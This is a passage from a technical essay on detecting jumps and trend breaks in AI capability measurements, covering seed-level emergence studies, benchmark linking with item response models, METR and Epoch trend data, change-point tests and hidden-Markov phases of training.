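Runs can also differ in whether they acquire an ability at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that this explains many sudden gains in scaling runs. They trained small transformers of various widths and depths, using 250 seeds per size for a counting task and 200 for addition. They then tested whether each model could handle longer examples than those in its training data. For addition, the training examples had lengths up to 35 and the test examples had length 40.

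At many model sizes, the distribution of scores across training runs had two peaks, one for runs that mostly failed and one for runs that mostly succeeded. On the addition task, the share of successful runs and the average score generally rose gradually with size. The most common score jumped when successful runs began to outnumber failed ones.

Zhao and colleagues then followed individual seed numbers across model sizes. On the counting task, seed 93 gave a sudden rise and seed 205 an almost steady one. Both patterns are therefore possible, but these seeds were the most extreme of 250, so they are weak evidence of what is typical. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the same seed number gives unrelated starting weights to models of different sizes. Each scaling curve is therefore a series of separate random draws.

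Such draws can often look sudden. Suppose that five model sizes have success probabilities of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, and that a run scores 80% if it succeeds and 20% if it fails. The average score then rises in a straight line from 26% to 74%. With only one run per size, there is a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 20% to 80%, a 41% chance that the score falls at least once as size increases, and a 2% chance that the curve is flat. An analyst who saw a clean jump might conclude that the ability needs a particular model size, even though the probability of success rises by the same amount at each step.

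On the addition task, one change was sudden for the whole population of runs. Good performance first appeared in models with three layers or, when width varied, two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so an experiment with one run per size would probably overestimate the threshold.

They looked for the same pattern in language models by randomly resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They trained 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model on each of several mixtures of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU data, most versions scored near 0%. With 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around or above the guessing level. The 1.5-billion-parameter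 model had no group near 0% at 10% MMLU data.

The two peaks also appeared in a continuous measure of loss, so the scoring rule alone didn't create them. But the versions near 0% had failed to learn the answer format, so their scores are a poor measure of their knowledge of the exam subjects. All the versions shared most of their starting weights, which made them less independent than models trained from scratch. The evidence from the small transformers has fewer of these problems, but those models are less like ordinary language models.

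The consistent accuracy of the repeated Pythia runs doesn't contradict these results. Most benchmarks combine many skills, so successes on some can offset failures on others. Ten seeds can also miss an uncommon outcome. If 10% of runs fail, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten will.

### Jumps at random times

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) used the ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes to study when individual abilities appear. Each task was a single prompt. One contained a string followed by a copy missing its last token, which the model had to supply. An ability counted as present if, at the end of training, the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

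To find when an ability first appeared, Baherwani and colleagues tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, discarded the half that couldn't contain the change, and repeated the process. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The search works only if a model keeps an ability once it gains it. They report checking that this was true, but the search would be a poor way to find regimes that recur.

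The copying ability appeared at very different times in runs of the same size. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between one checkpoint and the next. Later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a rise between two of them happened within about 2 billion tokens of training.

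Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether changes in attention caused the gain. They took the last checkpoint without the ability and the first one with it. For one attention head at a time, they replaced the earlier checkpoint's attention pattern (the weights that the head gives to earlier tokens) with the later checkpoint's and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. Transferring the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together recovered most of the improvement. For copying, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the text that the model needed to copy.

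This is good evidence that the attention patterns caused much of the gain, because the rest of the earlier model stayed the same. The evidence is slightly weaker because Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. They also ran an experiment on artificial tasks, pushing the attention heads towards the known correct pattern from the start. The long plateau before learning disappeared, which supports the same explanation.

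A single prompt keeps the measurement precise but tests an ability narrowly. Baherwani and colleagues found that performance on different prompts for the same task improved at different training steps, which made it harder to identify the important heads and to measure trends across sizes. The score on a benchmark made of many such prompts could therefore rise gradually within a single run.

To see whether the prompts depended on a common mechanism, they compared the top 16 heads for different copying prompts in seven of the 410-million-parameter runs. The overlap averaged 4.7 times chance level, but in one run it was only 1.4 times. The prompts therefore seem to rely on partly shared mechanisms. The tasks were elementary and every model had fewer than 1 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to more complex abilities in larger models.

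### Two peaks in a mixture model

A Dirichlet-process mixture suits the final scores of many seeds because their order doesn't matter. If 30 of 80 runs score near 20% and 50 score near 80%, the mixture can represent them as two clusters, each with its own level and spread. With a concentration parameter of 1, it predicts that the next run has a 37% chance of joining the low cluster, a 62% chance of joining the high one and a 1% chance of starting a new cluster. A single bell curve would be centred near 58%, where no run scored.

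To model several sizes together, the analyst can use the iHMM's hierarchical Dirichlet process with a set of weights for each model size instead of each state. All sizes then share the same clusters but can weight them differently. In the example with five sizes, the mixture would keep the score levels near 20% and 80% and raise the weight of the high cluster from about 10% to 90%. It could represent a gradual change in the probability of success without implying that any single run scores 50%. If the scores of successful runs also improve with size, the levels need to change too, or the mixture will create extra clusters to fit the higher scores.

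With few seeds, the mixture can't estimate the success rate precisely. If six of ten runs succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Two clusters also don't always produce two peaks, because two equally common bell curves less than two standard deviations apart form a single peak. Zhao and colleagues therefore used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the observed scores are from the closest distribution with a single peak. For the Qwen versions trained with 10% MMLU data, a distance as large as the one they found would arise less than once in 1,000 times if the true distribution had one peak.

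Two peaks in the final scores don't show how quickly the successful runs improved. To study that, the analyst can fit one iHMM to the full series from every run, with the same set of states for all runs but a separate sequence of states for each. Researchers have fitted ordinary hidden Markov models across seeds in this way, using statistics of the networks' weights. For the ten runs whose average was a straight ramp, the shared model would have one state near 20%, another near 80% and a separate jump time for each run.

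## Test suites that change

Sharing states between runs makes sense only if a score of 80% means the same thing in every run, and a change of test can alter what it means. Suppose the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a model's ability and the question's difficulty:

P(right) = sig(ability − difficulty)

As in the mouse model, sig turns log-odds into a probability. A model with ability 1 scores 73% on questions of difficulty 0 and 38% on questions of difficulty 1.5. The model is the same in both tests, but with 1,000 questions in each, the drop is about 17 times the standard error of the difference. An iHMM fitted to the percentages would almost certainly infer a new regime.

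A change of test can also hide a real gain. If ability rises by 1.5 just as the questions get harder by 1.5, the score stays at 73%.

### False changes on the same test

Saturation makes steady progress appear to stop. On questions of difficulty 0, a rise in ability from 0 to 1 adds 23 points to the score, while a rise from 3 to 4 adds only 3. Ability estimates also become very uncertain near the ceiling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model had nearly saturated METR's tasks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours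 are unreliable on that suite.

Leaked questions have the opposite effect. If a fifth of a test leaks into the training data and the model memorises the answers, a score of 50% becomes 60%. The increase looks like a gain of 0.4 units of ability and appears all at once in the first model trained after the leak.

Measured capability also depends on prompts and tools. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) compared two sets of testing software on the same tasks. With the new software, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. The intervals around these figures are wide, but a task-by-task comparison showed that o3 scored significantly better with the old software.

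Rescoring can change results even when nobody reruns the model. The same update revised 53 existing tasks. For 26 of them, METR changed its estimate of how long the task takes a human, which directly affects every model's horizon.

### A change of suite that altered the trend

The January update also removed 15 tasks and added 73, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The estimates for early models mostly fell and those for recent models rose, so progress looked faster:

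| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Growth between them | 26-fold | 61-fold |
| Doubling time these two imply | 187 days | 148 days |

With the new tasks, METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks these tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

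METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and the oldest would have needed different tools. Its long-run chart therefore joins old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new figures for GPT-4 and later models. The 35% cut to GPT-4's horizon falls at the join and removes about four months of progress at the long-run rate. The overall doubling time stayed at 196 days, so the join barely affected the average trend, but a search for breaks could easily detect the join as a break.

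METR changed the suite again in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer.

### Linking old tests to new ones

Item response models separate the ability of whoever takes a test from the difficulty of its questions. In a common version,

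P(model i answers question j correctly) = sig(aⱼ × (θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θ is ability, b is difficulty, and a controls how sharply the question separates able models from less able ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst has to fix both by convention. For example, adding 5 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction.

Changing the test suite is harmless as long as something connects the old tests to the new ones. Suppose model A takes only the old suite and scores 73%, while model B takes only the new one and scores 62%. If both suites have difficulty 0, A is better, with an ability of 1 against B's 0.5. If the new suite instead has difficulty 1.5, B has an ability of 2 and is clearly better. No number of extra questions of the same kinds would show which model is better.

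Testing a third model on both suites can show how much their difficulty differs. If the model scores 50% on the old suite and 18% on the new one, the new suite is harder by 1.5 logits. Keeping some old questions in the new suite also works, because their difficulties are already known.

A poor link also creates a false jump. With 200 questions in each suite, the difficulty gap estimated from that one bridging model has a standard error of 0.23, and any error shifts every later ability by the same amount. Ten bridging models would reduce the standard error to about 0.07 if their errors were independent, but they may not be, because models from one company tend to have similar strengths. If all the bridging models are unusually good at the new suite's subject, the analyst will think the new suite is easy and underrate the models that come after.

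### An iHMM for ability

These two kinds of model fit together naturally. The iHMM controls how ability changes, and the item response model turns ability into scores:

sₜ ~ π_{sₜ₋₁}

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + g_{sₜ} × Δₜ + ηₜ

y_{tj} ~ Binomial(nⱼ, sig(aⱼ × (θₜ − bⱼ))), for each test j that model t took

The rows π come from the sticky prior, as before. Each state k has its own rate of improvement g_k, Δₜ is the time since the previous release, and η is a small random step. For checkpoints of a training run, the second line could instead give each state its own level of ability. To look for jumps between releases, an analyst would also add a jump term, like the δ in the borehole model.

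In the joint model, each test's difficulty bⱼ is constant over time, so swapping one test for another can't by itself change θ. In the opening example, if one AI model takes both tests, the joint model can fit scores of 73% and 38% with a single ability and two difficulties.

A test that a model didn't take is missing data, and the likelihood leaves it out. This is safe if the reason for skipping the test is unrelated to the score the model would have got. But companies choose which scores to publish, and one that runs ten tests and reports the best five raises its model's apparent ability by about 0.74 standard deviations of the test-to-test variation. If the company has always done this, the whole curve is too high but has no false break, whereas starting partway through adds a false jump.

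The joint model cannot separate ability from difficulty if every question changes at the same moment as the regime and no model takes both suites. The data then determine only the change in ability minus the change in difficulty. In the example, this is −1.5, which could mean a much weaker model, a much harder test or any mixture of the two. The split depends on the priors. If the prior standard deviation is 0.2 for a change in ability and 1 for a change in difficulty, the joint model attributes 96% of the drop to the test, however many questions there are.

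If nothing links two test suites, researchers can't use the model to rule out a regime change at the switch between them, even when the regime stayed the same. For a training run, they can fix this by running the new suite on some old checkpoints. For commercial models, this may no longer be possible once the company has withdrawn them.

Leaks break the assumption that a test's difficulty is fixed. An analyst who suspects a leak can treat the test as a new one from the suspected date, provided that other tests still link the periods before and after it.

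### A Rosetta Stone for benchmarks

The largest published exercise of this kind is Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rescales the results. It uses an item response equation for whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score(m, b) = sig(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. They fitted the equation by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover only 19% of the possible pairs. To keep models and benchmarks linked, they dropped models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

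On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Frontier models, meaning those that set a record when they came out, improved by about 0.55 units a year. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped random benchmarks, this rate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on any single test.

They also looked for signs that companies were training towards particular tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that companies report than on ones they don't, a difference equal to about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so this is at most weak evidence of such training.

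The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is hard to estimate because few models do well on them, and scores near zero don't show exactly how hard a test is. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates this difficulty. The method also gives each model a single capability score, which doesn't capture specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so replacing image tests with coding tests could make Anthropic's progress appear to accelerate.

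Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that mean the same amount of improvement everywhere on its scale. More data may not fix this deeper problem, which matters for trend breaks because stretching the upper half of a scale twofold makes steady progress look twice as fast there. Ho and colleagues' sigmoid rules out some stretches, but a version with straight lines instead of curves predicted the scores about equally well, so the data don't fully determine the scale's shape.

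### How soon a doubled pace shows

Ho and colleagues simulated an acceleration to test whether the method could detect it. In their main example, capabilities rise steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising at its earlier pace. Each simulated model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks. The analyst sees only the scores and estimates capabilities from them. The analyst then fits two joined lines to the frontier models' estimated capabilities and reports an acceleration if the second slope is steep enough relative to the first.

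The method detected the doubling about three months after it began. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long. Surprisingly, the method detected fourfold and eightfold accelerations hardly any faster than a doubling.

When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress instead, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If an analyst thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that progress has accelerated, a reported acceleration raises that chance only to about 40%, even if the method never misses a real one. Ho and colleagues sensibly recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

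Slopes over short periods are hard to measure. With one frontier release a month and noise of 0.05 units in each capability estimate, a pace estimated from three months of releases has a standard error of about half the normal pace. The method also chooses the break date, which makes a steep final segment more likely to appear by chance.

On real data, the method put a break in spring 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new slope is 1.95 times the old one, just under Ho and colleagues' threshold of 2. The break comes some months before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, though reasoning models are the obvious explanation. Growth in METR's horizons also seemed to speed up in 2024, but both results use many of the same models.

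### Scanning the releases for a break

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a more careful test in October 2026. The test measures how well a model designs machine-learning experiments and learns from the results, while a separate AI writes the code. The main result is a compute multiplier. If human experts need 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

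Their test is a Chow scan. They fitted one line to the logarithm of the multiplier before each release date and another after it, using only dates with at least three models on each side. They calculated how much better the two lines fitted than a single line, and put the break at the date where the improvement was greatest. To account for the search over dates, they ran the same scan on 3,000 artificial series with no break.

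The scan put the break at 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before then and every 3.0 months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the artificial series had a break that strong. The date is less certain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled tasks and runs, 48% of the samples gave the same date and 20% gave the release date of GPT-5.4.

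TasteVal has its own linking problem, because GPT-4 is too weak to compare directly with an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with one of three references (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0) and linked the references using models within range of two of them. The ratio between references varied up to ninefold across tasks. But the break also appeared in at least 91% of samples when they compared every model directly with the experts, so the linking probably didn't create it.

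The choice of measure matters more. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored each model by the quality of its final result, regardless of how much computing it used. The same scan found no significant break in this measure (p = 0.12), which doubled every 14.6 months throughout. One likely reason is that results improve slowly late in a run, so a slightly better method can save many hours while adding little to the final score. Both measures are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions about whether research ability accelerated.

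Even the strong result doesn't show that the change was sudden. The scan tests whether two lines fit better than one, and they would also fit a smooth upward curve better. If the logarithm of the multiplier followed a parabola, splitting it in the middle would reduce the squared error sixteenfold, even though a parabola has no break. This is the staircase problem again, with sloping lines instead of flat steps. A fairer test would also fit a curve, but the scan used only 17 models, which may be too few to distinguish a curve from a sudden change in slope.

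### One exponential or several S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani proposed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that progress was about to slow. They fitted a single S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models. Its inflection, the point where growth stops speeding up, fell on 6 June 2025.

They also fitted a model with two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for the gain from reasoning:

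horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Its inflections were in November 2024 for the base and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. The idea is that a series of separate technologies, each with its own S-curve, can look like one long exponential, and that progress continues only as long as new technologies arrive.

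Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and acknowledge testing it on the data they fitted. The single curve was also fragile because they minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, not its logarithm, so the newest models dominate the fit. A 10% miss on a horizon of 173 minutes counts as much as a 17-minute miss on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes. METR also points out that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

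The single curve was probably too low even when the paper appeared. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection, so METR's best horizons around June 2025, which ran from 94 minutes for o3 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, imply a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 and absent from the paper's data, reached about 4.8 hours on the same suite, though with a very wide interval.

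The two-curve forecast has also failed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still found rapid improvement four months after the forecast's predicted slowdown. According to Newsroom America, METR's November results show some capabilities still growing exponentially. This check is inexact because the new suite's tasks can alter the trend, but continued exponential growth is hard to reconcile with a plateau.

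Scores on the Epoch index also show no sign of levelling off. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reports a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high. Jaffe and Sherburn put GPT-5.2 at 153.5, so the best scores rose by about 20 points in 11 months, or 22 points a year. Epoch had earlier estimated a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two models are weak evidence for a rate, and Epoch re-estimates the scale as data arrive.

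This doesn't rule out slower progress on work that these tests measure poorly. Newsroom America reports that METR ran its own trial of AI-designed evaluations and its staff judged none useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index are 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times Google's. Such an extrapolation also links two suites, and it is risky because an error of 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by about 45% in Ho and colleagues' conversion, which they estimated from much weaker models.

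If another advance like reasoning occurred, an analyst could always keep the S-curve account by adding a third curve. An iHMM can also add states, but it assigns a probability to a new state before one appears in the data. Ge and colleagues' forecast assigned no probability to a third technology, so it had to predict a plateau.

### Safety rules that depend on the rate of progress

Company safety rules give these tests practical consequences. Anterola and colleagues compared what the rules of three companies say about AI that speeds up AI research:

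| Company and date of rule | Size of acceleration | How long | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice the pace expected without much help from AI | Not stated | Plausibly the automation of research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially" above historical rates | Not stated | Use of the model in AI development |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five times the pace of 2024 | Several months | The model itself |

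Testing OpenAI's rule requires a detector that can find a large, lasting change in slope. Google DeepMind's rule can't be tested until someone defines "substantially". Anthropic's is the hardest to test because it compares the actual pace with an unobservable one, the pace without AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for three quarters of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.25 times the old one, so the relevant ratio is 2/1.25 = 1.6, not 2. No trend-break test or iHMM can separate AI's contribution from the rest of the increase using scores alone.

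The size of the threshold also determines how soon anyone can tell. The table below uses the same noise and monthly releases as the earlier example, and assumes that the analyst already knows the normal pace and the date of the change:

| Months since the change | Standard error, as a share of the normal pace | Doubling, in standard errors | Fivefold rise, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 2 | 8 |
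| 6 | 0.21 | 5 | 19 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 12 | 49 |

A fivefold acceleration should be obvious within three months. A doubling of the rate would take about six months to detect, and longer if the analyst also has to estimate when it began.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all three companies: progress at least five times faster than trend, over at least three months. They measure the pace from two scores:

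rate = (new score − old score) / time between releases

They compared the score of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, with the 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the 16.4 points a year at which Anthropic's earlier models had improved. If each score has an error of 2 points, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.5, counting only the uncertainty in the new rate. The case clearly fails a fivefold test but might pass a twofold one. Crossing the fivefold threshold would take a gain of about 20 points in three months, roughly as much as the best scores on Epoch's index rose in the 11 months to November 2026.

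Anterola and colleagues point out that the baseline has to stay fixed. If the analyst keeps updating it, a continuous acceleration raises the baseline too and may never trigger the rule. The choice of baseline period matters just as much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's progress with access to internal evidence. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. That baseline begins at about the time of Ho and colleagues' break. If both estimates are right, the same progress would be nearly four times as fast as the pace before 2024.

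Outsiders can't easily check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The value 2 is also well inside the interval, so it was uncertain whether the pace had doubled, even with privileged access.

### What an iHMM could add

The tests above are for a single break. Ho and colleagues found theirs in spring 2024 and Jaffe and Sherburn found theirs in December 2025, in different measures. If one series contained both breaks, a single-break test would return only one date, which might be either break or a point between them. An iHMM with a rate for each state could include both breaks and give a probability for each possible date. If progress later slowed to its 2023 pace, the model could reuse the 2023 state and draw on the old releases to estimate its rate. A joint model would also include uncertainty about the links between tests in the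 probabilities for break dates. An analyst who treats index scores as exact will be too confident about a break near a change of suite.

The number of releases limits this analysis. With 17 models, TasteVal's two-line fit to the compute multiplier improves the log-likelihood by about 14 units over a single line, well above the penalty of 7 for a new state in the ramp example. For the quality of the final result, the improvement is only about 6 units, so the iHMM would probably keep one state. It would then give the same result as the simpler scan on both measures, and add little except a probability.

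A third regime would be much harder to support, because three separate lines, two break dates and a noise level make nine unknowns for 17 models. Recognising a return to an earlier pace is harder still, because the iHMM has to estimate the current pace precisely enough to match it with the earlier one. After three monthly releases, the standard error of that estimate is half the normal pace, so the iHMM could hardly distinguish the pace before 2024 from the pace after it. The result would depend mostly on stickiness and on the prior for the rates.

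Pooling releases from several companies would provide more data, perhaps a hundred releases instead of a few dozen. Each company would have its own sequence of states, but all would share one list of rates, as in the shared model for several seeds. But the companies buy similar chips, copy each other's methods and test on the same benchmarks, so if they all speed up in the same month, that is much weaker evidence than several independent speedups. The apparent speedup could even come from a single change to a benchmark they all use.

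## Phases of training and jumps in capability

Companies release few models, but a training run can provide more than a hundred checkpoints, which researchers have used to divide training into phases. A phase here is a state that a hidden Markov model assigns to checkpoints based on measurements of the network's internals, usually its weights. A jump in capability is a sudden gain in what the network can do. A change of phase and a jump in capability can each happen without the other, because the weights can change for thousands of steps with little effect on the network's answers, and a small change in the weights can sometimes change many answers at once.

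### Fitting states to a network's weights

The method comes from Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. They trained 40 networks with different seeds on each of several small tasks. At every checkpoint they computed 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average, spread and overall size (the L2 norm). They rescaled each statistic within each run and fitted one finite hidden Markov model to the runs, without using test scores. They chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters.

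One task was modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. Networks learning this task often show "grokking". They first memorise the training examples but fail on new ones, and much later their error on new examples drops sharply.

The fitted model had six states. Every run started in state 1 and reached a low error in state 3. Some went there directly, some through state 2, and some through state 5 and then state 2. Of the three runs that Hu and colleagues show in detail, the direct one learned fastest and the one with the longest route learned slowest. The share of time that a run spent in each state explained 98% of the variation in how long the runs took to learn. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because a slow run necessarily spends more checkpoints in the states that come before success. Hu and colleagues say that they are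 not forecasting.

Memorization, one of the two abrupt changes in grokking, happened without a change of state. The error on the training examples fell almost to zero within state 1. Hu and colleagues then made training more stable by adding a normalization step and using smaller batches. The networks learned about 30 times faster, and all 40 followed a single chain of three states. Memorization still happened within one state, and generalization happened within another.

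Image classification showed the opposite mismatch. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, learning was smooth and hardly depended on the seed. The fitted model still had five states, and all 40 runs went through them in the same order.

This chain is not evidence of jumps. Each state has a constant average, so the model turns a steady trend into a series of steps, as it did with the ramp of benchmark scores. After the rescaling, a straight ramp covers about 3.5 standard deviations, so five equal states would have averages about 0.7 apart. A list of the transitions would then show a clear shift at every boundary, even though nothing sudden had happened there. The agreement between runs isn't evidence of jumps either, because one model fitted to 40 similar smooth curves will divide them all in similar places.

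The number of states also depended on what Hu and colleagues measured. For CIFAR-100, selection by BIC gave five states with all 14 statistics but ten with the L2 norm alone. The networks were the same, so neither number can be a count of events in training.

Forks in the chain are more informative. When Hu and colleagues removed two stabilising features from the image classifier, 29 of the 40 runs moved from the first state to one associated with fast learning, and 12 to one associated with slow learning (at least one run did both). The fast group needed about 3,500 steps on average and the slow group about 7,300. A fork like this is good evidence that runs developed differently, but it doesn't show how abruptly any of them changed.

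### Five phases in the repeated Pythia runs

Van der Wal and colleagues applied the same method to their repeated Pythia runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. They used five states at every size, which was close to the number that BIC preferred. The average steps at which the runs changed state were:

| Parameters | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
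| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410 million, without two outlier runs | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

These changes don't line up well with the gains in accuracy. The models started to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000, and their average accuracy on other tests began to improve at about step 1,000. Both gains began before the first change of state in models of every size. The fourth change, around step 100,000, doesn't match any obvious change in the scores.

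The changes also look suspiciously evenly spaced. In the 14-million-parameter models, the four phases after the first change last 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. Dividing a slow drift in the weights into discrete states would produce much the same pattern. The phases are less regular in the other model sizes, and some of their boundaries may mark real changes in the pace of training.

Only two of the 50 runs returned to an earlier state, and they were the two 410-million-parameter runs whose training loss spiked. Both entered the third state too early, skipped the usual fourth one and later fell back. Their accuracy also dropped sharply, but long after the unusual sequence of states began. This is the best evidence in the study that phases can show something that scores don't show. The return means only that the 14 statistics looked more like those of an earlier state.

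Van der Wal and colleagues also tried to predict each run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. At 410 million parameters, the prediction explained 99% of the variation between runs (an R² of 0.99). But one of the two outlier runs supplies about four fifths of that variation, so the high R² mostly reflects how well the regression fit that one bad run. At 160 million parameters, where no run went wrong, the R² was 0.03. At the three smallest sizes, R² ranged from 0.41 to 0.75, but a regression with up to four free predictors and only ten runs would reach about 0.44 by chance.

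Van der Wal and colleagues also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to make the prediction reliably, and by then a typical run had already gone through all its changes of state. A developer who stopped a bad run at that point would save at most a sixth of the training.

### States compared with equal blocks

Comparing the fitted states with blocks of equal length is a simple way to check whether a boundary is meaningful. Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, did this for a different kind of series. Guan divided two collections of online posts into consecutive periods and trained separate classifiers on each period, with ten seeds. The Reddit posts, labelled by type of misinformation, covered 35 periods of 60 days, and the Yelp reviews, labelled by star rating, covered 56 periods of 90 days.

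Guan aligned the networks' hidden units to make their weights comparable, then reduced each network's weights to three numbers. He averaged these numbers over the seeds and fitted a hidden Markov model to the resulting sequence. The model could only stay in a state or move to the next, so it could not return to an earlier one. BIC was best with 11 states for the Reddit data and 16 for Yelp, although the Yelp sequence visited only 15.

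The test was whether a classifier worked better on periods that shared its state than on other periods. It did, even after Guan allowed for the fact that periods in the same state are also closer in time. But equal blocks did nearly as well:

| | Advantage within fitted states | Advantage within equal blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.1092 | 0.1041 |
| Yelp | 0.0184 | 0.0167 |

The advantage is a difference in F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. Equal blocks captured 95% of the advantage on Reddit and 91% on Yelp. Guan attributes this to a few large shifts in each timeline that almost any division would catch, with the hidden Markov model only refining their positions. A slow drift would also produce a similar result, since neighbouring periods would resemble each other wherever the boundaries fell.

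The study provides little evidence about jumps in capability, because each network was trained from scratch instead of being a checkpoint of one run, and the states mostly followed changes in the mix of labels. Still, it is well worth copying its test of whether the states predict something that was not used to fit them, and whether they do so better than a division that needs no model.

### Internal changes that come before an ability

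Phases might be more informative about capability if the internal measurements were more specific than the size and spread of all the weights. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) measured a specific mechanism in five series of Pythia checkpoints. Language models copy repeated text partly with "induction heads", attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and attend to what followed it. Induction heads depend on other heads that attend to the previous token.

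After 1.07 billion tokens of training, or about step 512, the previous-token score was already ten times its starting level, but the models still gained only 0.022 nats (units of log-likelihood) from seeing a random sequence repeated. At the next checkpoint tested, the gain was 9.7 nats. The previous-token heads also appeared first in two other model families, OLMo-1 and OLMo-2.

Here the ability jumped, on a continuous measure, after an internal change had already begun. How long before the jump that change began is much less certain. In OLMo-2, the induction heads had formed by 1 billion tokens and the ability had appeared by 21 billion, but the model wasn't tested in between. A specific skill can also decline after it appears. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, later lost part of the mechanism, and its induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by about step 32,000.

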